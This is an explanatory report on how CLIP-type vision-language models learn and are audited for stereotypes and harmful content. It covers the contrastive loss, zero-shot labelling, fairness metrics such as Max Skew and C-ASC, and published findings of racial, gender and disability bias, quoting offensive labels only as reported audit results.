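# Measuring and removing stereotypes and harmful content in vision-language models

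## How vision-language models connect pictures with words

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. Some of these models, called embedding models, turn pictures and sentences into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that software can measure how well a picture and a sentence match. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Other models are generative, which means they write text about a picture or draw a picture from text.

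The training material comes mostly from the web, in amounts too large for anyone to check by hand. Models learn the names of dogs and buildings from it, but they also learn stereotypes about groups of people and become able to find, describe or draw hateful, sexual and violent material. In *Debiasing vision-language models for vision tasks*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) give the example of the text "doctor", which scores closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women. Researchers call reducing such faults debiasing, and understanding most of this work requires knowing how a model computes such scores.

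### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources and trained two neural networks on them together. The image encoder converts an image's pixels into a vector, and the text encoder converts a caption into another. A final linear step gives both vectors the same number of entries, so every picture and caption becomes a point in one shared space.

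The score for a match is the cosine similarity, meaning the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors equals their dot product.

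Before training, these scores mean nothing. Training gives them meaning one batch at a time, and Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. For a batch of $N$ pairs the computer scores every image against every text, which fills a grid of $N\times N$ cells: $N$ of them hold true pairs and the other $N^2-N$ hold mismatches. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

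$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the matching text's share after a softmax converts image $i$'s scores against all $N$ texts into shares that add up to 1. The second fraction is the matching image's share when text $i$'s scores against all the images are converted the same way. The loss falls as both shares approach 1. It depends on how far a true pair outscores the mismatches in its batch, so adding the same amount to every score would not change it. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small lead in score affects the shares. Training also adjusts $\tau$, but Radford and colleagues limited it so that the scores were multiplied by at most 100 before the softmax.

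CLIP's training loss depends only on which text appeared with which picture, not on whether the text is true, fair or decent. If web pages often put pictures of certain people next to certain words, moving the embeddings of those pictures and words closer together lowers the loss. CLIP therefore learns these associations the same way it learns what a golden retriever looks like.

Radford and colleagues chose this design because it made training more efficient. They first trained a network to predict captions word for word. A simpler model that predicted which words occur, ignoring their order, learned to recognise objects three times faster, and switching to matching whole texts with images brought a further fourfold gain. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) still describes two-encoder contrastive training as the dominant approach. The best-known revision of this approach is SigLIP, which replaces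 the softmax with a sigmoid function that scores each image-text pair separately. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) explains that this loss is attractive because it needs no comparison across the full batch, and notes that many later models adopted it. SigLIP keeps the paired encoders and the shared space, so this report counts it as a CLIP-type model.

### Picking a caption and finding a picture

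CLIP can sort pictures into categories without being trained on those categories, a practice called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category, usually in the form "a photo of a ...". The text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. CLIP then picks the category whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector.

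Take three photographs and three captions, with made-up scores:

| Photograph | "a photo of a teacher" | "a photo of a doctor" | "a photo of a thief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: man reading on a park bench | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| B: woman with a stethoscope | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| C: man at a blackboard | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

To classify a photograph, the model compares the scores in its row of the table and picks the label with the highest score. It labels photograph B a doctor and photograph C a teacher, which are both sensible, but it labels photograph A a thief. The three scores for photograph A are low and close together, with "thief" ahead by only 0.02. Multiplying the scores by 100 and applying the softmax gives 84% for "thief", 11% for "doctor" and 4% for "teacher", which makes the small lead look like high confidence.

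Suppose the user adds a fourth caption, "a photo of a man reading", and it scores 0.29 on photograph A. The new caption gets 99% and "thief" drops below 1%, even though the picture and its similarity to the word "thief" are unchanged. The model can only choose the best caption from the list it is given, and none of the captions on the first list fitted the photograph.

Text-to-image retrieval, the basis of picture search, ranks the images by their scores in one column of the same table. For the query "a photo of a doctor", B ranks first, then A, then C. For "a photo of a thief", A ranks first even though none of the photographs shows a thief, because some image always has to come first. A search service can hide images that score below a minimum, but somebody has to set that minimum.

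The caption list also has a large effect with real pictures. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras, each with at least six hand-written captions to choose from, and it chose the right one 91.8% of the time. They then added a similar but wrong caption to each list, such as "parking lot with red car" when the right caption was "parking lot with white car". Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the similar but wrong caption 40.7% of the time.

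### The first warning

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) examined how this freedom to write one's own categories could harm people. An OpenAI team published it in the year of CLIP's release, and most of them had also co-written the CLIP paper. They used 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. Their label list began with FairFace's own 14 categories, one for each combination of seven races and two genders. They added three labels about crime ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person") and four that are not human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan"). Assigning any of the pictures to one of these seven added labels was an insulting error.

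CLIP gave 4.9% of the pictures a non-human label. For Black faces the rate was about 14%, and for every other group it stayed under 8%. Crime labels went to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. By race, the percentages were as follows:

| Group | Non-human label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 |
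| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The pattern in the non-human column matches an old racist slur. The crime column is harder to explain, since White faces received crime labels most often. One possible reason is that the labels compete, so a bad label can win more easily when the fitting one scores low. In a separate test, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP named the race correctly for only 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of all other faces combined. This explanation is a conjecture, but it shows why the rates from such a test depend on both the model and the list of labels.

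Agarwal and colleagues directly tested how the list of labels affected the results. Young people had fared worst, and the list had labels for men and women but none for children. When the team added the label "child", the share of three-to-nine-year-olds who received a crime or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. For people in their thirties, it fell only from 13.9% to 13.4%. The team called decisions about which labels to include "class design", and any developer who uses CLIP has to make them.

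The labels were not the only source of harm. Every face was compared with the same list, yet Black faces received non-human labels at more than twice the rate of White faces. Some of that gap may again come from how well the correct labels fit each group, but a face is labeled "gorilla" only if the model places that word closer to it than all 14 descriptions of human beings.

Radford and colleagues found a milder kind of association when they ran CLIP on portraits of members of the US Congress with a list of 300 occupations as possible labels. When they kept only labels with a probability above 4%, the top results were words like "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the cut-off to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. These associations were present at both settings, but the higher cut-off hid them from users.

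OpenAI's team presented these probes as preliminary, and larger audits followed. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024) found that as the training set grew, models assigned non-human labels less often but labels such as "criminal" more often.

### Where the encoders went next

People use CLIP to sort pictures, and developers also use it to assemble training sets for other models and to grade their output. Massiceti (2024), in *Explaining CLIP's Performance Disparities on Data from Blind/Low Vision Users*, reported that CLIP had more than 24 million downloads and warned that, because developers often use the trained weights unchanged, a weakness in them can have wide effects.

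A model that writes about images typically reuses an image encoder from another model. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and produces a vector for each. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the format the language model uses, and the language model processes them in its context alongside the vectors for words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model whose image encoder began with CLIP-style training. Because the language model never receives the picture, the encoder determines what visual information is available to it, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

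Several recent open-weight models start from encoders of this family. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL's encoder started from the published weights of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, and was trained further. Gemma 3 has a SigLIP-style encoder, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Kimi K2.5's encoder also began as a SigLIP model, but the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a second round of training on about a trillion tokens (the small units into which models divide text and images), in which the encoder learned from writing captions instead of matching them to images. How much of the original geometry remains after that much retraining is an open question.

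Some developers have begun to drop the encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models, most of which have a separate image encoder with frozen weights. The 12-billion-parameter version instead feeds raw image patches to the language model through a single matrix multiplication. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs at a range of sizes. Models without an encoder did worse throughout the range measured, but the gap narrowed with scale. The trend suggests they would catch up at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth of the training computation for a recent flagship model. For captioning, catching up would take much more training. A model without a borrowed encoder would inherit no associations from CLIP, though it could still learn similar ones from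 its own training pictures and text.

Some newer embedding models are built from language models that can already process images, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that their developers often keep the image encoder frozen during training.

Image generators have traditionally used CLIP's text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. The image network starts from random noise and refines it step by step, using those vectors at each step through cross-attention. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the vectors as control signals that steer the picture towards the features in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium combines the output of two CLIP text encoders with that of T5, a model trained only on text (*Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, 2026). In FLUX.1, T5 provides the main text signal and CLIP adds one summary vector (*FullFlow*, 2026). Newer systems have moved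 away from CLIP for encoding prompts. FLUX.2 Klein uses the language model Qwen3-4B, and Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL.

An association that CLIP has learned can therefore reach a captioning model through CLIP's image encoder or an image generator through its text encoder. Researchers disagree about whether it does so in a given product. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes bias in the vectors from bias in what a finished system does for its users, and reports many studies in which the first did not always lead to the second. Other researchers reply that nobody can guarantee that bias in the vectors won't affect the finished system. Later training can weaken an inherited association, and a language model or a second text encoder can mask it or add to it. Finding a stereotype in an encoder is a good reason to test the products built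 on it, because the encoder alone doesn't show how they will behave.

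## Choosing the target: unequal treatment, stereotypes or harmful content

"Bias" in a vision-language model can mean several faults, so a developer has to decide what to fix. A group disparity is a difference between demographic groups in how often the model gives a particular output. A stereotype association is a link between a kind of person and a trait, role or label that the image does not show, such as "terrorist" for a Middle Eastern face. A model has a harmful-content tendency when it is prone to retrieve, describe or draw hateful, sexual, violent or degrading material, whoever it concerns. The three often occur together, as when CLIP labelled Black faces "gorilla". But a model can have one without the others, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

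### Max Skew and harm rate

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, audited CLIP and OpenCLIP, a family of CLIP-type models trained on public web data, with one measure for disparity and another for frequency. Let $p_g(E)$ be the share of group $g$'s images whose best-scoring label belongs to a set $E$, for example labels about crime. For two groups $A$ and $B$, Max Skew is

$$S_{A,B}(E)=\frac{\text{higher of the two rates}}{\text{lower of the two rates}}-1$$

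where the two rates are $p_A(E)$ and $p_B(E)$. Put differently, Max Skew is the gap between the rates as a share of the lower one. It is 0 at parity and 1 when one group receives the label twice as often as the other. The harm rate ignores groups altogether:

$$h(E)=\frac{\text{number of images that receive a label in }E}{\text{number of all images}}$$

Suppose three invented models each label 2,000 portraits, 1,000 from each of two groups:

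| Model | "Criminal", group A | "Criminal", group B | Max Skew | Harm rate | People called criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12% | 8% | 0.5 | 10% | 200 |
| Y | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% | 600 |
| Z | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.15% | 3 |

Y has a perfect score on Max Skew and Z has the worst of the three, but ranking them by harm rate reverses the order. Y is clearly the worst for the people in the portraits: a member of group A is two and a half times as likely to be called a criminal as under X, and a member of group B almost four times as likely. Group A can still object that it receives 60% of the criminal labels under X, compared with half under Y. But switching from X to Y would be a poor remedy, because 400 more people would be called criminals.

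Z is harder to judge. Its skew of 1.0 comes from a single extra face, which could easily be chance. Al Sahili and colleagues had about 782 portraits for each combination of race and gender, so a rate of 0.1% would be less than one portrait per combination. But if a service ran Z on 50 million people from each group, it would wrongly label 100,000 people in one and 50,000 in the other, a real gap that would be worth closing.

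The habit of treating equal rates as the goal comes from decisions like lending. Lee and colleagues give the standard condition, called demographic parity, in which $\hat Y=1$ means that the model gives a positive decision and $Z$ is the person's group:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Z=0)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Z=1)$$

A Max Skew of 0 is this same condition. It makes sense for loans because a bank has to lend to somebody, and the question is how it divides the loans between groups. A model doesn't have to label anyone a criminal, and a portrait doesn't show whether the sitter has broken the law, so the right rate for that label is zero in every group. A stricter criterion, equality of odds, requires equal rates among people whose true outcome is the same. It doesn't help here either, because if every "criminal" label is an error, model Y makes that error equally often for both groups and passes.

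Real models show the same conflict. On FairFace portraits, Al Sahili and colleagues found that the larger of two CLIP models gave a crime label to 13% of the faces, with a Max Skew between men and women of 0.23. An OpenCLIP model with an encoder of the same size, trained on two billion image-text pairs, gave such labels to 3% of the faces, with a gender skew of 2.65. Choosing between them on gender skew alone would favor the model that gives crime labels to about four times as many people.

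For race, the audit averages Max Skew over all pairs of groups, which can hide large differences between particular groups. FairFace's seven racial categories form 21 pairs. If a model gave one group a label twice as often as each of the other six, and treated those six alike, six pairs would have a skew of 1 and fifteen a skew of 0. The average would be 0.29, which looks mild, and a reader couldn't tell from it which group had received the label more often. Audits that report such an average also need to report the rates for each group.

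### Portrayal and opportunity

Max Skew and harm rate count labels, but a label's effect on people depends on where it is used. Researchers distinguish allocative harm, in which people unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, from representational harm, in which a system demeans a group or leaves it out. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a system that could cause both. If it often mistakes female computer scientists for teachers, it reinforces an old idea about who is capable of technical work. If a university uses it to find candidates, it also excludes those women from the hiring pool.

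Allocative harm is easier to count than representational harm because it consists of particular decisions about loans, jobs or grades. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) calls allocative harm transactional and describes representational harm as a slow process that affects beliefs and attitudes and often causes unfair allocation. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered this link when they chose the words for their audit of CLIP in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. One of their examples is airport security software that classifies travellers' feelings from their appearance. If it matches "anxious" more closely to one group's faces, guards will search that group more often.

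A portrayal can do harm even when every label is correct. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses image-tagging systems that tend to describe men by their professions and women by their looks. For example, a system might tag a photograph of a male surgeon "surgeon" and one of a female surgeon "smile" and "long hair". If all three tags are correct, a test of accuracy would find no difference between the sexes. Over thousands of photographs, though, such tags suggest that men matter for their work and women for their appearance. A definition of bias based on accuracy misses this harm. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) uses such a definition, describing bias as a systematic error that makes accuracy differ between one entity and another.

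Katzman and colleagues count stereotyping as one of four representational harms. A system can also demean a group, for instance by tagging a religious community's wedding clothes as "costume". It can erase a group, for instance by finding no "person" in a picture of someone wearing a hijab. And it can reify social groups by treating fluid categories as natural and fixed, as software does when it sorts faces into two genders. Remedies for these harms can conflict. Deleting all tags for gender or religion stops a system from applying them wrongly, but it also erases these groups. Forcing the tags for Black and white football players into the same proportions removes a stereotype but may also hide real differences in the players' experiences.

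### Warmth and competence

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) includes positive and neutral stereotypes in its taxonomy, such as the "model minority" myth, which praises a group but still reduces its members to a type. A list of slurs and crimes would miss all of these.

Researchers describe the content of stereotypes using theories from social psychology, mostly the stereotype content model. According to this theory, people judge others mainly by warmth (whether their intentions are good) and competence (whether they can carry them out). *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to CLIP by comparing faces with captions such as "a photo of a friendly person". It also used a newer version with three axes. Communion is close to warmth, agency is close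 to competence but concerns social and economic success, and beliefs runs from progressive to conservative. Al Sahili and colleagues used the communion and agency axes in their audit.

A single scale from bad to good can hide stereotypes about disabled people. In surveys, people tend to rate most groups of disabled people higher on warmth than on competence. If a group scored +0.4 on warmth and −0.4 on competence, to use invented numbers, its average would be 0, the same as for a group about which people hold no view. A developer who used only that average could improve the score by making the group seem even warmer, which would make the portrayal more condescending.

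Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, measured both axes in 119,680 pictures from 17 image generators. For warmth they averaged CLIP's vectors for positive prompts, with words such as "friendly" and "trustworthy", and did the same for negative ones, with words such as "cold" and "selfish". The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction in CLIP's space:

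$$\delta_W=\frac{\bar z_{w^+}-\bar z_{w^-}}{\lVert \bar z_{w^+}-\bar z_{w^-}\rVert}$$

A picture's warmth score is the dot product of its vector with $\delta_W$. The competence score works the same way, but contrasts words such as "smart" and "confident" with words such as "lazy" and "ignorant".

Pictures of "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" people scored lowest on both warmth and competence, so the generators did not reproduce the warm-but-incompetent pattern from the surveys. Their pictures are closer to the results of implicit tests, in which people link disability with less warmth as well as less competence. Lichtenberg and colleagues suggest that people taking a survey may give the answer they think is polite. It is also possible that CLIP, which did the scoring, gives lower scores to any picture with a wheelchair, and the study lists the measuring models' own biases among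 its limitations. Scoring warmth and competence separately was still useful, because it showed that prompts with the person doing something, such as reading a book, raised competence most, while prompts that added a gender, age or race mainly raised warmth.

### What counts as harmful content

Researchers who want to remove harmful content usually start from a list of subjects, often labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"). *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) retrained CLIP to avoid such material, using a list of twenty categories. Many concern cruelty or injury to people, such as abuse, harassment, hate, suicide and suffering. Others cover nudity and sex, blood, weapons, and offences such as vandalism, theft and drug use. The definition comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), a study of image generators.

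Most of these categories describe what a picture or sentence contains rather than whom it concerns. Hate and harassment often target a particular group, but blood and vandalism do not. The list is also broad enough to include the blood in a surgical training photograph, the weapons in a museum catalogue and the suffering in honest war reporting. Whether such a picture is harmful depends on who receives it and why, which a count of the twenty categories doesn't measure. None of the categories covers a search for "nurse" that returns only women.

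The study behind the definition collected 4,703 prompts that real people had written for image generators. Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures for prompts that plainly asked for them, and also for some that didn't mention anything inappropriate. Blocking malicious requests therefore deals with only part of the problem.

Sexual objectification, the treatment of a person as a body or a set of body parts, belongs to all three targets. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested nine CLIP-type models and several systems built on them. When a neutral prompt gave only an age and the word "girl", an automatic detector classed up to 73% of one generator's pictures as sexualised, and up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's. For boys, the figure never passed 9%. The generators therefore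 produced harmful content and also treated girls and boys unequally.

Eight of the nine models also reflected a sexual stereotype of women, placing ordinary photographs of businesswomen closer to sexual descriptions, relative to descriptions of their profession, than photographs of businessmen. A captioning system built on CLIP mentioned emotion less than half as often when women were partly clothed as when the same women, showing the same emotions, were fully clothed. A filter for sexual images would catch the generators' pictures but would not stop a hiring tool from using the sexual association with businesswomen. Requiring equal rates would be worse, because a generator could comply by sexualising boys as often as girls.

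Filters can themselves create disparities. Katzman and colleagues recall that when the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities. The harm rate may well have fallen, but those communities lost far more of their ordinary posts than other groups did.

### Is a stereotype only a disparity?

A sceptic could argue that unequal treatment and stereotypes are the same target. On this view, CLIP links Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" if it gives their faces a higher score for that word than other faces, and the stereotype would disappear if all groups had the same score. Several audits adopt this view in their definitions. Hamidieh and colleagues define bias as a disproportionate association between a word or concept and one demographic group compared with others, and Al Sahili and colleagues measure stereotypes about communion and agency with the same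 Max Skew that they use for crime labels.

Most people don't regard every disparity as a stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with men or with women. More than half agreed on a stereotype for only 13 objects, such as handbags for women and trucks for men. For 18 objects, nobody saw any stereotype. These included the keyboard, although earlier researchers had treated a model's tendency to see keyboards in pictures of men as a stereotype. Distinguishing stereotypes from other disparities therefore requires knowledge of what people in a given society believe, as well as numbers.

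The direction of a disparity matters too. Max Skew has the same value whether a model wrongly detects ovens twice as often in pictures of women as in pictures of men, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues had 100 people rate such errors from 0 (not at all harmful) to 9. Women rated errors that fitted a stereotype 1.06 points more harmful than neutral errors, and 0.73 points more harmful than errors that went against one. Among men, neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

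These ratings are modest and mixed evidence. In a larger study with 300 people, men were more upset by errors that violated stereotypes, especially when the software detected something like lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suspect anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and they argue that developers shouldn't give such reactions full weight. In a separate experiment with 600 people, a page of stereotyped search results produced no measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. The team attributes this to such effects building up over years and from many sources, which is plausible but untested here. The studies do establish that people experience disparities of the same size differently, depending on their content and direction.

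Some stereotypes are also hard to express as a gap between groups. Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as treating the members of a group as alike, and as different from others, based on a trait that supposedly marks a true member. Wheelchairs are treated as such a trait in the pictures that Lichtenberg and colleagues collected. Prompts about disabled or mobility-impaired people mostly produced wheelchairs, and the pictures varied little. The problem is that the generators show so few other ways of being disabled. Parity would be the wrong goal here, because wheelchairs should not be as common in pictures of "a person" as in pictures of "a disabled person".

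A model that generates text can express a stereotype in a single sentence. If it writes in a photo caption that gay men are unmasculine, a reader can recognise the stereotype without knowing how often the model writes such things about other groups.

Comparing groups is mostly the right way to detect stereotypes in embedding models, because these models produce only scores, and a score means little except in comparison with other scores. The comparison has to be made separately for each label, since pooling labels can hide stereotypes. Suppose a model labels 10% of one group "terrorist" and 10% of another "thief". If an auditor pools both words into one set of crime labels, Max Skew is 0, although the model shows two distinct stereotypes.

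The sceptic is wrong to treat a stereotype as only a gap between groups, because closing the gap does not always remove the harm. Raising every group's rate for "terrorist" to that of the worst-treated group would end the disparity, but the model would then apply the insult to everyone, as model Y does with "criminal".

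## Measuring stereotype associations in embedding models

Most audits of embedding models for stereotypes take the same steps. The auditors choose words, put them into captions, choose pictures of people, and have the model score every caption against every picture. They then combine the scores for each group into a single number and compare it with what chance would produce. The auditors make choices at every step, and some of these choices can reverse the result.

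### Words and captions

For their 2024 audit, Hamidieh and colleagues built a list of 374 words in ten categories, called So-B-IT (the Social Bias Implications Taxonomy). The printed list shows only nine of the categories: appearance, behaviour, education and wealth, criminal justice, health care, media portrayal, politics, religion and occupation. The tenth, with words such as "redneck" and "geek", appears only in the results. The team started from lists earlier researchers had made for language models and image captioning, asked GPT-3.5 for more words, and kept about 40% of its suggestions.

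A long word list can catch associations that nobody thought to look for, but it also includes words that don't measure stereotypes. "Actress", "waitress" and "policeman" are gendered by definition, so a model that links them to women or men is reflecting what the words mean. Occupation showed by far the largest gender differences of any category in the audit. Gendered job titles can't explain much of that, since only a handful of the more than 160 titles are gendered, but an auditor should still leave them out. Other words don't describe faces, and ranking portraits by their similarity to "apple" would give a mostly meaningless order. To find such words, the team compared a caption's similarity to its best-matching faces with the same measure for 10,000 common English words.

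In *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) measured whether a group's pictures lay closer to a set of 60 positive words or a set of 60 negative words. An average over 60 words is steadier than the score for one word, but it doesn't show what the stereotype is.

The choice of words matters even with pooling. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP-type models. They first used older sets of pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures, then sets that human raters had scored for pleasantness. The rated sets reduced the variance of the results by 34% in text-only tests and by about 5% overall.

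The words then go into captions. So-B-IT puts adjectives into "a photo of a/an ... person", nouns into "a photo of a/an ..." and activities into "a photo of a person who is ...". In the results for OpenCLIP, "terrorist" appears under both crime and politics, with scores of 1.05 and 1.11 for the same group of faces, most likely because the word went into a different template each time. Averaging over many templates makes a result depend less on the wording of any one. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used 80 templates for each label.

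### Faces and scenes

Hamidieh and colleagues compared their captions with portraits from the FairFace training set. A portrait shows little besides a face, so they argue that any link between the portrait and a word such as "felon" must come from the model.

The group labels on these portraits are a weak point because paid online workers judged each person's race, gender and age from the picture. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, preferred the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 portraits show people who stated their own race and gender. Appearance may be the better basis for a test of stereotypes, because airport software would react to how travellers look, not how they identify. But if the workers were more likely to label bearded men "Middle Eastern", a high "terrorist" score for that group would partly measure what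 CLIP associates with beards.

Religion, nationality, sexual orientation and most disabilities don't show in a cropped face. To cover them, Janghorbani and de Melo built MMBias, which has 250 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr for each of 14 groups. They used 10 to 12 search terms per group and cleaned the results by hand. The pictures show whatever Flickr's users associate with a group, and Janghorbani and de Melo acknowledge that they contain many stereotypes. When CLIP places pictures of physically disabled people close to "paralyzed", the result may partly reflect what the photographs show.

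Hausladen and colleagues avoided both problems by using 18,000 synthetic faces. The collection's makers started from 100 faces and produced six versions of each: an Asian, a Black and a White woman, and an Asian, a Black and a White man. They then varied the age, smile, lighting and pose of each version separately, giving 30 pictures per version. If a score changes between two pictures that differ in only one attribute, the researchers know that attribute caused the change. The collection covers only three races and contains no real photographs, although six common bias measures gave similar results on these faces and on real photographs.

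### From similarities to a score

Hamidieh and colleagues summarise the link between a caption $c$ and a group $G$ with a measure they call C-ASC:

$$\text{C-ASC}(c,G)=\frac{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\cos(c,x)-\frac{1}{|\bar G|}\sum_{x\in \bar G}\cos(c,x)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in G\cup\bar G}\,\cos(c,x)}$$

Here $\bar G$ is everyone outside the group. The numerator is the caption's average similarity to the group's faces minus its average similarity to all other faces. The denominator is the standard deviation of its similarities to all faces.

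Suppose a caption has similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 to the two faces in a group, and of 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21 to four other faces. The averages are 0.24 and 0.225, a gap of 0.015. The standard deviation of all six numbers is 0.0129, so C-ASC is 0.015 / 0.0129, or about 1.16. If the standard deviation were 0.03, the same gap would give a C-ASC of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation is useful because CLIP's similarities tend to be close together, so even a small gap can mean that most faces in one group have higher similarities than most in another.

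The audit also uses a second measure, which looks only at the 100 faces that match each caption best. If $p_i$ is the share of these faces that belongs to group $i$, and there are $n$ groups, the normalised entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i$$

Normalized entropy is 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when one group fills every place. With two groups, a 70:30 split gives 0.88 and a 90:10 split gives 0.47. Entropy doesn't show which group has the largest share, so an audit has to report the shares as well.

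C-ASC averages over every face, while the top 100 is closer to what a person using an image search would see. A moderate difference in average scores can make a group heavily overrepresented at the top of a ranking. For example, suppose one group makes up a seventh of 100,000 faces, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread inside and outside the group. A C-ASC of 0.37 would then give the group about 36 of the top 100 places, compared with the 14 expected from its share of the faces, and a C-ASC of 1.05 would give it about 88.

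The expected share is based on the assumption that every group should appear equally often. This is easy to defend for "terrorist" or "bossy", since neither can be seen in a face, but it is more contentious for "CEO", because more men than women run large companies. Hausladen and colleagues state that they judge bias against a statistically neutral standard, not real frequencies. An auditor who prefers real frequencies has to choose which country and year to take them from.

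Researchers also have to rule out chance. If a model picked 100 faces at random from a set with equal numbers of men and women, it would pick between 40 and 60 women about 95% of the time, so an entropy above 0.97 is not evidence of bias. So-B-IT's 374 words and FairFace's 14 combinations of race and gender make more than 5,000 pairs, so a few will stand out by chance. C-ASC is much less affected by chance because it averages over thousands of faces per group.

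Hausladen and colleagues add a correction that So-B-IT lacks. They found that even the caption "a photo of a person" fitted some groups better than others: similarities were highest for Asian women and lowest for Black men. They therefore subtract this neutral score from the score for each trait word $w$, and average the result over several templates $t$:

$$\Delta\cos(x,w)=\operatorname{mean}_{t}\left[\cos(x,t(w))-\cos(x,t(\varnothing))\right]$$

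The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the template contains no trait word. Without the subtraction, a group that matches captions about people unusually well would seem to be associated with every trait, good and bad. The neutral score is also worth reporting, because a lower score for Black men suggests that CLIP represents them as less typical examples of a person.

### Who matches which words

Hamidieh and colleagues examined four CLIP-type models and looked most closely at an OpenCLIP model trained on two billion image-text pairs. For five racial groups, the most strongly associated words about crime and about portrayal in the media were these:

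| Faces | Crime word | C-ASC | Media word | C-ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | psychopath | 0.32 | sassy | 0.52 |
| Black | felon | 0.37 | ghetto | 0.42 |
| Latino | gang-related | 0.20 | immigrant | 0.28 |
| Middle Eastern | terrorist | 1.05 | barbaric | 0.32 |
| East Asian | abnormal | 0.40 | oriental | 1.14 |

The table shows each group's highest-scoring crime word out of 28, so every group was likely to have a positive value. The 1.05 for "terrorist" is still far above the others. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average Middle Eastern face matches "terrorist" more closely than over 80% of all other faces do.

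The results for "homemaker" show why auditors need to examine race and gender together. More than half of the top 100 faces returned were Indian women, who would fill about seven places if all 14 combinations of race and gender had equal shares. A test of gender alone would have found the old stereotype linking women with housework but missed that it applied mostly to Indian women. "Farmer" mainly returned Indian men, and "CEO" mainly White men. Of the four models, OpenCLIP had the smallest racial differences by entropy but the largest gender differences, so a single ranking from best to worst would have hidden one of these results.

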